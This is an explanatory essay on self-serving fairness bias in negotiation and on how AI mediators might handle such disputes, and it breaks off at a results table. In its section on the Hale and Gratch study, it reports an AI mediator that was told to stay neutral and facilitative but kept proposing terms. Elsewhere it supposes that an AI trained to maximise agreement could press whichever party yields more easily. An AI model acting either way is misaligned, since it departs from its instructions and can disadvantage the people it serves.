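# How AI mediators should settle disputes in which each side's sense of fairness favours itself

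## Why both sides can sincerely believe they are owed more

When two people have to divide something, such as a fee, an inheritance or the cost of an accident, they often disagree about what would be fair, and each tends to favour the answer that benefits them. Some are bluffing, but many have gone over the facts, asked themselves what a neutral outsider would think, and sincerely settled on a figure that suits them. Psychologists and economists use the term self-serving, or egocentric, fairness bias for this tendency to sincerely judge what benefits oneself as fair. They have studied it since the 1970s, mostly with students.

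The bias is a problem for anyone trying to help both sides, and people can now ask an AI assistant to do that. The assistant could let the two sides decide what is fair, try to correct their judgement first, calculate a settlement from what each wants and what each would have without a deal, or judge the merits itself as an outsider would. The right approach depends a good deal on why both claims are inflated.

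A mediator is a third party who helps the people in a dispute (its parties) reach their own agreement but cannot impose one. An arbitrator is a third party whose decision binds them. *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration* (Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening, 2024) describes conventional arbitration as a process in which the arbitrator may impose whatever settlement she prefers once the parties have failed to agree. A negotiation that ends without agreement has reached an impasse, and what a party then gets is its fallback, which bargaining theory calls the disagreement point.

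### Ana, Ben and the $10,000 fee

In an invented example, Ana and Ben together earn $10,000 for a job that took 100 hours. Ana worked 60 of those hours, while Ben worked 40 and found the client. Ana thinks $7,000 would be fair for her, and Ben thinks $6,000 would be fair for him, so the two shares add up to $13,000. If they fail to agree, Ana gets $1,000, Ben gets $2,000, and the other $7,000 is lost.

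Ana and Ben each have a reasonable argument, but each asks for more than it clearly supports. Ana's best argument is for a split by hours, which would give her $6,000, less than she claims. Ben's figure assumes that finding the client justifies moving $2,000 away from the hourly split, which is possible, but the facts don't establish that amount.

If only money mattered, Ana and Ben should have no trouble agreeing, because any division that leaves Ana more than $1,000 and Ben more than $2,000 is better for both than an impasse. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, ask why people often fail to agree even when they have plenty of room to agree and every chance to talk. Their explanation is that negotiators compare what they get with what the other side gets, and will give up money to avoid a settlement they consider unfair.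 Claims based on the past seem to have an especially strong influence. *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining* (2002) tracked such entitlements through whole negotiations and found that they affected the opening offers, the concessions, how long the bargaining lasted and whether it ended in agreement.

### Bias, bluff and principle

Ana's $7,000 could be a bluff. If she privately thought $6,000 was fair and asked for more to leave room to come down, the higher figure would be a bargaining tactic rather than a result of bias.

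Their disagreement could also be one of principle. Perhaps Ana believes that only work earns a fee and that introductions earn nothing. If she would still believe this after finding a client herself, her view does not depend on her stake, and two outsiders with nothing to gain could have the same argument she and Ben are having. Her judgement is biased if, had she been the one who found the client, she would have sincerely believed that finding clients matters.

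*Self-Serving Biases in Bargaining* (Kohnz, 2006) formally defines a party as biased relative to the other if her idea of a fair division gives her more than the other's idea would, and she believes her own idea is impartial. The definition compares the parties with each other because two-person bargaining has no outside standard of the right answer. That is sensible for a model, but it does not distinguish bias from principle. Two people with firm and opposite convictions would meet the definition if each conviction happened to favour the person who held it.

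Experimenters get round this by assigning roles at random. The convictions people bring with them are then spread about equally across both roles, so any average difference between the two sides has to come from the role. This works for groups, but nobody can rerun a single dispute like Ana and Ben's with the roles swapped. A mediator who hears Ana's view about work and introductions cannot tell from the view alone whether it is a principle or a bias.

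In a 1979 questionnaire by Messick and Sentis, respondents imagined that they had worked 10 hours at a task and someone else 7, or the reverse. They were told that the person who worked 7 hours had received $25, and were asked how much the person who worked 10 hours should get. Thompson and Loewenstein report that, on average, people who imagined working 10 hours thought $35.24 was fair for themselves, while people who imagined working 7 hours thought $30.29 was fair for the other person.

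Two ordinary rules were available. Equal pay per hour would give the longer worker $35.71, and equal pay per person would give $25. People in the longer worker's role chose almost exactly the hourly figure, while those in the other role chose an amount about halfway between the two. Neither answer is outrageous, and nobody had to invent a principle to reach it.

Those hours and dollars were hypothetical. An earlier experiment by Van Avermaet, which Thompson and Loewenstein also describe, used real money and was closer to Ana and Ben's situation. Each participant worked through a questionnaire, learned how long another person had worked and how many sections they had completed, and then received $7.00 and an envelope to post the other person's share. When one measure favoured the participant and the other favoured the absent person, participants kept $3.98 on average, or 57 percent. They kept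 $4.68 when both measures favoured them, and $3.33, just under half, when both favoured the other person. The instructions did not ask for a fair share, though, so some of this may be greed.

### The mock lawsuit

Loewenstein, Issacharoff, Camerer and Babcock designed the experiment that most of the later argument relies on, and published the first results in 1993. In it, a motorcyclist sues a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. One student plays the plaintiff and another the defendant. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and both know that the other has the same pages. A judge who has also read the material has set an award of $30,560, which the students don't learn until the end.

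Autor (2006) describes the procedure in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. Before bargaining, each student guesses what the judge awarded and estimates what settlement a neutral third party would consider fair. A good guess at the award earns a small bonus. The pair then has 30 minutes to settle, in six rounds of five minutes. At the end of each round, both submit sealed offers. If the offers overlap, the case settles at the midpoint. If they don't, each side loses $5,000 in legal fees and the talks continue. After a sixth failure, the judge's award takes effect, and by then each side has paid $25,000 in fees.

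The 1993 study had 160 students. Chao, Robertson and Yokum (2018), in *Crowd sourcing and data analytics*, give its figures:

| Average judgement | Plaintiffs | Defendants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted award by the judge | $38,953 | $24,426 | $14,527 |
| Fair settlement | $37,028 | $19,318 | about $17,700 |

The judge's actual award was close to the midpoint of the two predictions. Although the prediction had a right answer and the students were rewarded for finding it, their roles still led them to different predictions. They differed even more about what was fair, where no answer could prove anyone wrong.

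Bluffing is a poor explanation for these gaps. Landeo (2014) points out in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions* that students in these experiments knew the other side would not see their judgements. A plaintiff who exaggerates what is fair during a negotiation may get a better offer, but gains nothing by exaggerating on a form for the experimenter. Exaggerating the prediction could also lose them the bonus for accuracy. That bonus was one dollar in the 1995 version, so students had only a weak incentive to be accurate, but they had no incentive to exaggerate.

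Pairs were less likely to settle when their predictions of the award were further apart. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave the same case to 49 pairs of business students, some of whom also received an exercise meant to reduce the bias. The plaintiff's prediction exceeded the defendant's by an average of $6,562 in the 39 pairs that settled and $41,800 in the 10 that did not.

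Optimism can lead to impasse for financial reasons, though these don't explain everything. In a standard model that Landeo summarises, a case goes to trial when the plaintiff's expected award exceeds the defendant's estimate by at least the sum of their legal costs. Two students who hold out to the end pay $50,000 in fees between them, so at the outset even a gap of $41,800 between their estimates leaves room for a deal that both should prefer to the judge's decision. That room shrinks as they pay fees each round, and by the last round there are no savings left to offset the difference in their expectations. This explains why deals fail late, but not why pairs fail to settle early, before they have spent much on fees. Reluctance to accept an unfair settlement seems to be part of the reason.

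Thompson and Loewenstein had seen a similar pattern in a simulated wage dispute, with 21 pairs of business students who could exchange written offers but not talk. Those playing the union thought $10.61 an hour was fair, and those playing management thought $10.46 was. For each extra dollar between a pair's two figures, the strike lasted 13.6 days longer. At the average gap of 15 cents, that comes to about 2 days of an average 7.4-day strike, so on these numbers disagreement about fairness accounted for a real but minor part of the length of the strikes.

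### Does the bias cause the impasse?

A stubborn or combative temperament could also explain a correlation between biased judgement and failed talks. People with that temperament might both guess optimistically and refuse to settle, in which case their view of fairness would be a result of their temperament and not the reason the talks failed.

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) dealt with this by varying when students learned their roles. One group learned them before reading the file, making the two judgements and bargaining. The other group learned them after reading the file and making the judgements, just before bargaining. Everybody bargained as a plaintiff or a defendant with the same money at stake, but only the first group had read the file knowing which side they were on. The experimenters expected this to matter because, in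 Autor's summary, it is easier to take in information in a biased way than to revise an unbiased estimate.

Landeo reports that students who knew their roles from the start showed significant gaps on both judgements, and that their bias was larger than that of students who learned their roles late. Those who knew from the start also reached impasse more often and took longer when they did settle. Autor notes that the timing of the role no longer seems to make a difference of its own once the differences in perception are taken into account. This is what one would expect if the biased reading made settling harder.

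The design rules out stubbornness as the explanation, since stubborn people were as likely to be in one group as in the other. A smaller problem remains, which is that students who knew their side while reading also had longer to prepare a case for it. The extra preparation may have made them bargain harder for reasons that had little to do with what they believed was fair.

Nearly 25 years later, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory, whereas the original pairs had talked face to face. Students who knew their role before they studied the case again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller. Hippel and Hoeppner also ran a Bayesian replication analysis, which calculates how far new data should shift confidence between competing models. It gave most of the credibility to the null model, in which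 the timing of the role makes no difference to settlement. They attribute this to the small size of the effect under tightly controlled conditions, and they count the replication as a success.

That verdict looks generous, because although the effect is in the right direction, statistically it is hard to distinguish from zero. This is weak support for the claim that biased fairness judgements are a major cause of failed negotiations. It weakens the claim that people make such judgements much less, since that claim also rests on the questionnaire, the wage dispute and the 1993 lawsuit. A mediator can be fairly confident that Ana's and Ben's sense of fairness leans towards their own interests, but less confident about how often this bias stops people like them from agreeing.

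### How one file produces two verdicts

Thompson and Loewenstein describe several ways the bias might arise. People may perceive the facts differently from the start. In a study by Hastorf and Cantril, Princeton students watching film of a rough football game saw the Dartmouth team commit more than twice as many infractions as their own, while Dartmouth students watching the same film counted about the same number on each side. People may also take in everything but later recall mainly what helps them, or recall everything but give more weight to the helpful parts.

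In one experiment, 180 people bargained in pairs over teachers' salaries, with one person representing the union and the other the school board. Those who had received background information then took a surprise memory test, listing every fact they could remember on either side. On average, they recalled 4.18 facts that favoured their own side and 3.52 that favoured the other. The more lopsided a person's memory was, the more self-serving their idea of a fair salary, although this link was only marginal among the teachers. However, when people rated the importance of the facts they had recalled, they rated those favouring their own side no higher than the others. This suggests that the bias comes from which facts people remember rather than how much weight they give them.

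Hippel and Hoeppner found the opposite emphasis. In their data, self-serving weighing of the legal arguments accounted for the whole of the effect that knowing one's role had on settlement. (How much one can learn from explaining the whole of a very small effect is another matter.)

The two findings may be more compatible than they look. Thompson and Loewenstein's participants rated only the facts they recalled, and Thompson and Loewenstein concede that people might have discounted an unwelcome fact while reading and so failed to recall it. The original lawsuit experiment gave students a printed list of 16 arguments, eight for each side, so they could not forget any while rating how important a judge would find each one. Both results could arise if people weigh evidence selectively as they take it in, with the effect appearing later as gaps in memory or low ratings, depending on what the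 experimenter measures.

Why people do this is less settled. Landeo traces the research on litigants to the theory of motivated reasoning, which holds that people who want a certain conclusion attend to the information that supports it. Another explanation is that people's own contributions come to mind more easily. Ross and Sicoly found that married couples' estimates of their own share of the housework generally add up to more than 100 percent. They also found that people claim too much responsibility for bad things, such as starting arguments, which wishful thinking is unlikely to explain. Ana remembers working her 60 hours, but she wasn't there when Ben won over the client.

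In the mock lawsuit, though, the students had no memories of the crash, only the file, so the bias must have come from reading it with a side to defend. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* offers a plausible explanation for why the effect lasts. Arguments that people make in one role become easier to bring to mind, and continue to influence their judgements in a later role. Spamann (2024) prefers the neutral term "role-induced bias" because the bias persists after people have left the role, when it no longer serves their interests.

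To form a self-serving view of what is fair, people need information they can interpret in their own favour. In the salary experiment, some pairs received only the payoffs, while others also read a page of background that independent readers had judged to favour neither side. Of the pairs without the background, 43 percent settled on the obvious even split of $25,000, compared with 22 percent of the pairs who read it. The background also raised the salary that the teachers' side considered fair, though it had no clear effect on the board's side and did not directly lengthen the strikes. So a mediator should not count on bringing the parties together by giving them both the full and balanced record.

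### Teachers, school boards and trial lawyers

Real negotiators usually have to decide which comparison counts, and that leaves more room for bias than any file does. In *Choosing the Wrong Pond*, Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein (1996) studied pay negotiations between Pennsylvania teachers' unions and school boards, in which both sides argue from what comparable districts pay. The researchers asked each side which districts it considered comparable, then matched the answers with data on salaries and strikes. The districts the unions listed paid teachers more than those the boards listed. Strikes were more common where the pay gap between the two lists was larger.

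This is the best evidence that the pattern exists outside the laboratory, but it is weaker than the laboratory evidence on what causes the pattern. Autor lists the difficulties: the answers may have been strategic, some third factor may explain both the lists and the strikes, and nobody was assigned to a side at random. A union official who names well-paid districts in a survey may be preparing her bargaining position, or she may have held strong views about teachers' pay long before she took office. The lawsuit experiments ruled out both explanations, which the survey cannot do.

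Professional experience does not appear to solve the problem. Chao and colleagues describe a survey of 481 American litigators, each with a case heading for trial, who named the minimum outcome they would count as a win and estimated their chance of getting it. The median estimate was 70 percent, but only 56 percent achieved their minimum, so the lawyers erred in the same direction as the students. However, the survey measured optimism about outcomes, not judgments of fairness, and it covered only one lawyer per case, so it cannot show that the two sides' views diverge.

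### Seeing it only in the other side

When Babcock and colleagues told disputants about the bias before they negotiated, the disputants came to expect it in the other party but seemed to think that they themselves were immune. This is probably because a person who weighs evidence selectively doesn't notice doing so. She remembers reading the file and reaching a conclusion. When the other party reads the same file and reaches a conclusion that favours him, she naturally attributes it to self-interest.

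Losing in court doesn't reliably show people their bias either. The same researchers observe that a litigant would have to go to trial many times, and keep doing worse than she expected, before she could see a pattern in her errors. Even then, she could blame unfair judges.

This blindness may do more harm than the bias itself. In Kohnz's model, one party proposes a division and the other accepts or refuses, and both dislike departures from what they consider fair. Suppose there is $100 to divide, and a refusal leaves the proposer with nothing and the responder with $40. The proposer thinks an even split is fair. The responder thinks he should get his $40 first and then half of the remaining $60, for a total of $70. If both have a moderately strong dislike of unfairness, the responder will refuse anything below $60, while the proposer would offer as much as $80 to avoid a breakdown, so they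 can still make a deal despite disagreeing about fairness. A proposer who understands the responder's view of fairness offers $60, and he accepts. A proposer who mistakes her own view for the impartial one assumes that he also thinks an even split is fair. She calculates that he will accept about $43 and offers that, but he refuses and she gets nothing.

In the model, it would be enough for each party to know what the other considers fair. The disputants who had learned about the bias had part of this knowledge, since they expected the other side's view to be slanted, but they settled no more often than before. The difference may be that Kohnz's well-informed proposer treats the responder's view as a fact about him and allows for it. Someone who believes the other party is biased is more likely to think that the other party should give way. If Ana thinks the facts support her figure of $7,000,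 Ben's $6,000 looks to her like a mistake or a bargaining ploy, and conceding to it feels like rewarding him for being unreasonable. Ben sees her figure the same way.

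## The view that the mediator should leave fairness to the parties

Once Ana and Ben each see the other's figure as a mistake or a ploy, a mediator who asks which of them is right only joins an argument they can't finish. Many mediators instead find out what each party needs, help them look for a deal, and let them decide whether it is fair. An AI assistant that worked this way would never tell Ana or Ben what either of them deserves.

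American mediators have a professional reason to leave fairness to the parties. Self-determination is the first rule in the *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005) of the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution. It means that the parties themselves make a free and informed choice about whether to settle and on what terms.

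### The case for staying out of it

Parties know things about their own lives that an outsider can't easily weigh. For *MedAIting with the Mediators* (2026), Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues interviewed 21 professional mediators in the United States and the United Arab Emirates. One of them, who handles divorces, described clients in violent marriages who knowingly accept less than a court would give them, because a court case would keep them married for longer. A mediator who compared such a settlement with the likely judgment would call it unfair and might try to stop it, which would leave the client worse off in her own view.

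Relying on the parties' consent also avoids an objection that either could raise to an outside standard. If a mediator divides the fee by hours, Ben can object that he never accepted hours as the measure. If he agrees to a figure himself, he may later regret it, but he hasn't lost money because someone applied a rule he rejects. A mediator who overrules him also risks taking Ana's side in what is really a disagreement of principle.

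People may also be more likely to keep agreements they made themselves. McEwen and Maiman studied small-claims courts in Maine around 1980 and found that defendants paid in full far more often after a mediated settlement than after a judgment. The cases were not randomly assigned, though, and people who are willing to settle may also be more willing to pay.

Facilitators can also draw on research into procedural justice, the study of how people judge procedures rather than results. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people are more willing to accept an unfavourable result if they consider the procedure fair, and that having a say is a large part of what makes it seem fair. In a 1990 experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, students received a work target. Some could comment before the experimenter set it, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who commented beforehand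 thought the procedure fairest, but even those who commented afterwards, when it could make no difference, thought it fairer than those who could not comment did.

This helps facilitators, but it should also worry them. Ana may accept $5,500 if she felt heard in the conversation and refuse it if she didn't. Feeling heard might also lead her to accept $3,000. The research helps explain why people are content with mediated settlements, but it doesn't show that they should be.

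### Facilitative and evaluative mediation

*Understanding Mediators' Orientations, Strategies, and Techniques* (Riskin, 1996) gave the two approaches their usual names. An evaluative mediator assumes the parties want guidance on what a proper settlement would be. She assesses each side's case, predicts what a court would do, and may propose terms. A facilitative mediator assumes the parties can work out a settlement themselves if they can talk properly, so she asks questions and helps them develop their own proposals. Riskin crossed this evaluative-facilitative scale with a second one, which runs from a narrow definition of the problem (who gets how much) to a broad one (what each party needs).

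An evaluative mediator might tell Ben that $2,000 is a lot to ask for an introduction. A facilitative one would ask him what went into finding the client and what he hopes to get out of it in future.

Mediators still argue about the distinction. *Mapping Mediation* (1998) accepts that mixed processes can be useful but objects to calling a process mediation when a neutral third party evaluates the dispute. John Lande argues in *We Should Replace Mediation Models with a Unified Conceptual Framework*, a 2021 Wolters Kluwer blog post, that both models rest on false assumptions, and he points out that Riskin has criticised the framework too.

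In practice, mediators' approach seems to depend on the kind of dispute. Among the mediators Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed, those in divorce and workplace cases mostly kept to facilitation, while those in business disputes and small-claims courts steered the parties more. One divorce mediator asked, "Who am I to be telling them how they should resolve their situation?"

Another interviewee had seen how passing judgement can harm a mediation. He had brought in a junior colleague to help with violent tensions between Central American and Armenian students at a school. The colleague, who shared a background with the Central American students, began talking to them in Spanish slang and telling them they had done wrong. The Armenian students withdrew and the talks stalled. The colleague's criticism of the other side might have pleased them, but they seem to have noticed mainly that he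 was on familiar terms with it.

A mediator's opinion also carries more weight than an opponent's. The New York State Bar Association's *Lawyer-Mediators and ABA Opinion 518* explains that lawyers may puff up a case as advocates but not as mediators, because parties expect a frank assessment from a neutral and rely on it. An AI's opinion can carry this weight too. One of the 21 mediators described a case in which an AI suggested a settlement figure, and the negotiation then stuck to that figure and stalled.

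### How a facilitator would handle Ana and Ben

An AI facilitator would begin by telling Ana and Ben that it won't decide anything and checking that both want to take part. Each would then give their account of the job. The facilitator would summarise each account until the speaker agreed that the summary was right, which mediators call looping.

The mediator then tries to find out why each party wants what it claims. In the textbook example, two people quarrel over an orange, but one wants only the pulp and the other only the rind, so cutting it in half would waste half the pulp and half the rind. Of the 21 mediators, 17 relied on open-ended questions to learn the parties' reasons, and 13 used private sessions, in which people can admit things without losing face. Some systems start earlier, by preparing each party alone. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) found an AI broadly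 comparable to human mediators at this preparation.

Suppose Ana says in her private session that the client thanked only Ben, and that she needs public credit for the work to attract her own clients. Ben says in his that he expects Ana to take the client's next job without him, so he wants to be paid for the introduction now. Part of Ana's $7,000 is then meant to make up for the lack of credit, and part of Ben's $6,000 is there in case Ana leaves him out of the next job.

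With their permission, the assistant tells each of them what the other is worried about and asks what they could offer. Ben could publicly name Ana as the project lead, and would lose little by doing so. Ana could promise him the first chance at the client's next job, which she can spare if the credit brings her other work. They might then divide the money $5,500 to $4,500.

This trade-off could satisfy both of their original claims. Suppose the credit is worth $1,700 to Ana and costs Ben $200, while the next job is worth $1,700 to Ben and costs Ana $200. Ana's package is then worth $7,000 to her, and Ben's is worth $6,000 to him. Real trade-offs will rarely satisfy both claims, but they don't have to. Ana can accept the package and still believe that the fee alone should have brought her $7,000, as long as she prefers the package to her $1,000 fallback and to anything else that Ben would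 accept.

Before they sign, the assistant tests whether the deal will hold. It might ask Ben what happens if the client never comes back, and Ana whether she would still keep her promise if the client approached her directly. Then it drafts the agreement for both of them to check.

### An AI mediator in a live dispute

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested how well an AI could mediate a heated quarrel. Each of 164 online participants played the seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer, who had bought it for a sick nephew, said it was the wrong one and wanted a refund. The seller thought the buyer had misread the listing. Each had posted a bad review of the other, and they had to settle the refund, the reviews and any apologies.

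Beforehand, each seller divided 100 points among these issues to show how much each one mattered. Sellers could earn a bonus of up to $3 by getting what they valued, but got no bonus if either side walked away. An AI model, GPT-4o, always played the buyer and had 57 of its 100 points on the refund. Hale and Gratch used an AI because attempts to settle these disputes tend to fail when a seller answers an angry buyer with anger, and many human buyers don't get angry.

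Some sellers had an AI mediator, some had a novice human mediator, and some had no mediator. In the AI version, a small model read each message and rated the need for intervention from one to ten. When the rating passed seven, a larger model wrote a message to both sides. The human and AI mediators had nearly the same instructions, and both could see how the parties had allocated their points.

| Mediator | Disputes | Ended in impasse | Impasse rate |
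|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 26 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 32 | 54.2% |
| Human novice | 50 | 29 | 58.0% |

Differences of this size could easily arise by chance (p = .53). The groups were also too small to reveal a modest benefit, since reliably detecting a fall from 54 to 47 percent would take roughly 800 disputes in each group. The experiment therefore does not establish whether AI mediation prevents impasse, though it makes a very large effect unlikely.

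The AI did seem to calm the sellers. On a scale from zero to one, the negative emotion in their messages fell from 0.24 just before the AI intervened to 0.18 just after. It did not change significantly with a human mediator, or at comparable moments in disputes without a mediator. But these scores came from another AI model. Its scores for anger correlated moderately with human ratings (.58), but its scores for fear and sadness, which went into the same measure, hardly matched them.

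The AI also suggested trade-offs more often, at 38 percent of the points where it could have spoken, compared with 7 percent for the human mediators. In one message, it offered the parties a choice of two complete packages. Under one of these, the buyer would apologise, and the seller would take down or update a review and give a 20 percent store credit. In a typical human message, the mediator told both sides that they would have to make some compromises.

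It is less clear whether these suggestions left people better off. Parties who care about different things have more to trade, so Hale and Gratch measured how far the two sides' priorities differed and added up the points each side won. The more the priorities differed, the better disputes with the AI mediator scored relative to those with a human mediator, but this effect was only marginally significant (p = .056). Taken separately, the sellers' points showed a significant effect (p = .04) but the AI buyer's did not (p = .16). Walking away scored zero, so the totals reflect both how good the deals were and how often the parties made one.

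Both mediators could also see what each side cared about without asking, which Ana and Ben's mediator could not do. Even so, about half the mediations failed. In one, with a human mediator, the seller agreed to a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey, and the buyer agreed to return it. But the buyer would not apologise, the seller said they didn't negotiate with customers like this, and the buyer walked away. Since they had already largely agreed on the refund, a clever trade-off might not have saved the deal.

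The AI's behaviour is awkward for the view that a mediator should stay out of fairness. It had instructions to be neutral and to guide the parties to a voluntary agreement, but it kept proposing terms. Hale and Gratch suggest that language models may naturally lean towards evaluative mediation. An AI that offers Ana and Ben two packages has already chosen which of many possible deals they will consider first, and some of those deals are better for Ana than others.

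Earlier studies by the same group give weaker evidence that AI can mediate. In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale, Kim and colleagues asked 106 people to compare an AI's intervention in a recorded dispute with a novice's, and 71 preferred the AI's. In a second study, human novices mediated 98 live disputes, and the researchers then worked out where an AI would have stepped in. In the half of the disputes where the novice's timing was closest to the AI's, 11 percent ended in impasse, compared with 29 percent in the other half. But the AI never spoke to these disputants, and the difference may only reflect how easy the disputes were. An easy dispute gives a novice or an AI little reason to step in, so their timing matches, and the parties settle anyway.

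The second study also offers little support for the hope that a mediator makes people feel fairly treated. The parties thought better of the process when they had reached a deal, whereas an intervention by the mediator made no significant difference. (The mediators rated their own performance higher than the parties did, so they may have had a self-serving bias of their own.)

The most encouraging result comes from a setting where the parties had already agreed. In Yang and Nyarko's *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), 344 people negotiated the sale of a web domain in pairs. After some pairs had made a deal, an AI interviewed each side privately about its interests and proposed a revised deal, which took effect only if both accepted. Both accepted 87 percent of the time. This kind of facilitation is safe because each party can fall back on the deal it has already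 accepted. Ana and Ben are still struggling to reach a first deal, so they have nothing to fall back on.

### Common ground without money at stake

The best-known test of AI mediation concerned politics. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built a system named the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and tested it with 5,734 people in Britain. Members of small groups privately wrote their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate an election and choose the winning statements. Members then criticised the statement they liked best, and the system revised it.

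To compare the system with people, the researchers had one member of each of 75 groups act as mediator, with some training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred. The groups chose the AI's statement over the human's 56 percent of the time. In three larger samples, the groups moved towards agreement, as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question widened by about eight percentage points on average. This didn't happen when people only read one another's opinions. It did seem to happen in the rounds where the human mediator's statement had won, so the procedure may explain the shift more than the AI does.

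People in the minority made up 29 percent of a group on average. Their opinions had a weight of 29 percent in the system's first statements and 36 percent in the revised ones, so the system did not simply side with the majority.

Ana and Ben would benefit less from it. The participants were discussing public policy, and none of them stood to gain or lose money from the wording of the group statement. Such a statement can also record that some members disagree, whereas every dollar of the fee has to go to somebody. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three did divide money, but among charities rather than themselves. They were about equally satisfied, and felt about equally well heard, with or without an AI facilitator.

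*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) compared an AI that addressed a whole group with one that worked with each member separately. Groups of three had to pick the best candidate from information scattered among them. The AI that addressed the whole group was best at bringing out the relevant facts, while the one that worked with each member was better at helping the group choose correctly when it had limited knowledge. Unlike that task, a dispute about what Ben's introduction was worth may have no correct answer.

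Tessler and colleagues suggest that people may endorse a group statement because they think the process was fair, even when they don't fully agree with the statement. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg replied that this trust may come from misunderstanding how the system works, since its designers had to choose how to rank statements and tune the models. If they are right, people may be accepting a result because they wrongly believe the procedure is objective.

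Tessler, Evans and colleagues, who designed the system, also note in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026) that participants who never meet have little chance to build trust or empathy, which may matter more in resolving a conflict than in drafting a statement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes a more basic objection from Volpe, that building a system to maximise consensus may conflict with letting people reason their way to their own views. In a dispute over money, training an AI to maximise agreement could teach it to press whichever party gives way more easily.

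### When one side can hold out longer

Suppose Ana needs money this week and offers to take $1,500, leaving Ben with $8,500. Both do better than their fallbacks and both consent, so a strict facilitator has no grounds for objecting. The same split could result if Ben were simply more stubborn. He would then get more money because he sincerely believes he is owed it, and the mediator would have helped him get it.

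Many mediators do step in. Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed one who recalled a divorce in which the husband "wanted the wife on the street", and said he worked on the husband until they reached a fair agreement. He must have had some idea of what was fair, whatever his official role. *Bridging the Theory and Practice Gap* urges mediators to be more aware of their power, which includes deciding when to step in.

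Neutral treatment can also help a party who acts in bad faith. Garcia Ayala and colleagues imagined a program that displays each side's position and the range in which they might agree. If a lawyer made an extreme demand just to obstruct the talks, the program would display it as though it were a genuine need, and the range would appear to shrink. The mediator could ask everyone to ignore the demand, but would then be visibly taking sides.

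Parties may accept an agreement and still be dissatisfied with it. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) describe AgentMediation, a simulation in which language models play both the disputants and the mediator. They ran it more than 14,000 times on 330 real Chinese civil disputes. When all the disputants were told to put the others' interests first, 97 percent of the mediations succeeded, but the disputants' average satisfaction was only 53 out of 100, compared with 61 when all of them were told to look for a deal that suited everyone. Chen and colleagues call outward agreement without satisfaction "surface-level consensus".

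This illustrates the worry but does little to confirm it. The disputants were AI models instructed to act out a temperament, and without those instructions their satisfaction was 55, hardly higher. The simulations also suggest that stubbornness is risky. When one party had instructions to pursue its own interests at the others' expense, the success rate fell from 82 to 29 percent. A stubborn party may still have done well when mediation succeeded, since Chen and colleagues didn't measure which side got better terms.

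Facilitators have a good reply about power, which is that a mediator who can't impose a settlement can't protect Ana from Ben's walking away by announcing what is fair. Telling Ben that $8,500 is too much doesn't improve Ana's fallback, and he can still leave with his $2,000 while she gets $1,000.

But Ana's position also depends on her beliefs, which a facilitator can influence. In a private session, the assistant could ask her what she thinks Ben would lose if the talks failed. She might realise that by leaving he would lose $6,500 to avoid paying her a little more, and that his threat to leave is not very credible. Eleven of the 21 mediators used reality checks of this kind as the parties neared agreement. A mediator can also turn down cases in which one party is too frightened to choose freely, although some of those interviewed take such cases when they think mediation will help the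 victim.

Some facilitators would like an AI to go further than they do. One divorce mediator said that people often overestimate how well they would do in another process. She added that she can't tell them so, but an AI could give them the odds. The AI would then be evaluating their chances in court, though not necessarily what they deserve.

Facilitators can reasonably say that a shallow agreement may be all Ana and Ben need. If they never work together again, a settlement both can accept is enough, and neither has to admit being wrong. Lingering resentment matters more if the deal depends on Ana keeping her promise about the next client.

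Facilitation helps least when the parties have nothing to trade. Suppose Ana doesn't care about public credit and the client has closed down. Then every dollar she gains is a dollar Ben loses, and asking about their interests reveals only that both want the money. The assistant can keep them talking and remind them what they would lose by not agreeing. But each still sincerely believes they deserve the larger share, and a mediator who leaves fairness to them can't question either belief.

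## The view that the mediator should first correct each side's judgement

If mistaken beliefs are keeping Ana and Ben apart, a mediator could try to correct those beliefs before anyone discusses terms. Suppose Ana reconsiders the job and admits that there would have been no fee without Ben's client. She now thinks $5,700 is her fair share. Ben admits that he can't justify an extra $2,000 for one introduction, and comes down to $4,300. Their figures now add up to $10,000, so each can have what they think they deserve.

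This would help when the parties have nothing to trade, which is when facilitation helps least. It should also leave less resentment, because Ana wouldn't be signing a deal she still thought unfair. The mediator only has to get both parties to look harder at their own claims. It doesn't have to know the right split, and the parties still make the decision.

Correcting each side's judgement first can work only if bias is part of what stops people from settling and the mediator can reduce it. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, reviewed their own group's experiments and concluded that the bias causes impasse and that correcting it makes impasse rarer. The weak replication of the lawsuit experiment has since made the causal claim less certain. Whether a mediator can reduce the bias seems to depend on the method and on which belief needs correcting.

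### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

The best evidence for this approach comes from the 1997 experiment by Babcock and colleagues, which used the mock lawsuit between the motorcyclist and the driver. The 98 business students bargained for points towards their grade in a negotiation class. After reading the file as plaintiff or defendant, about half the pairs did a short written exercise. They read that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case and are then surprised by the judge's ruling, and were each asked to list the weaknesses in their own case. The other side never saw the list. All the students then predicted the judge's award and bargained as usual.

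| | No exercise (26 pairs) | Listed weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
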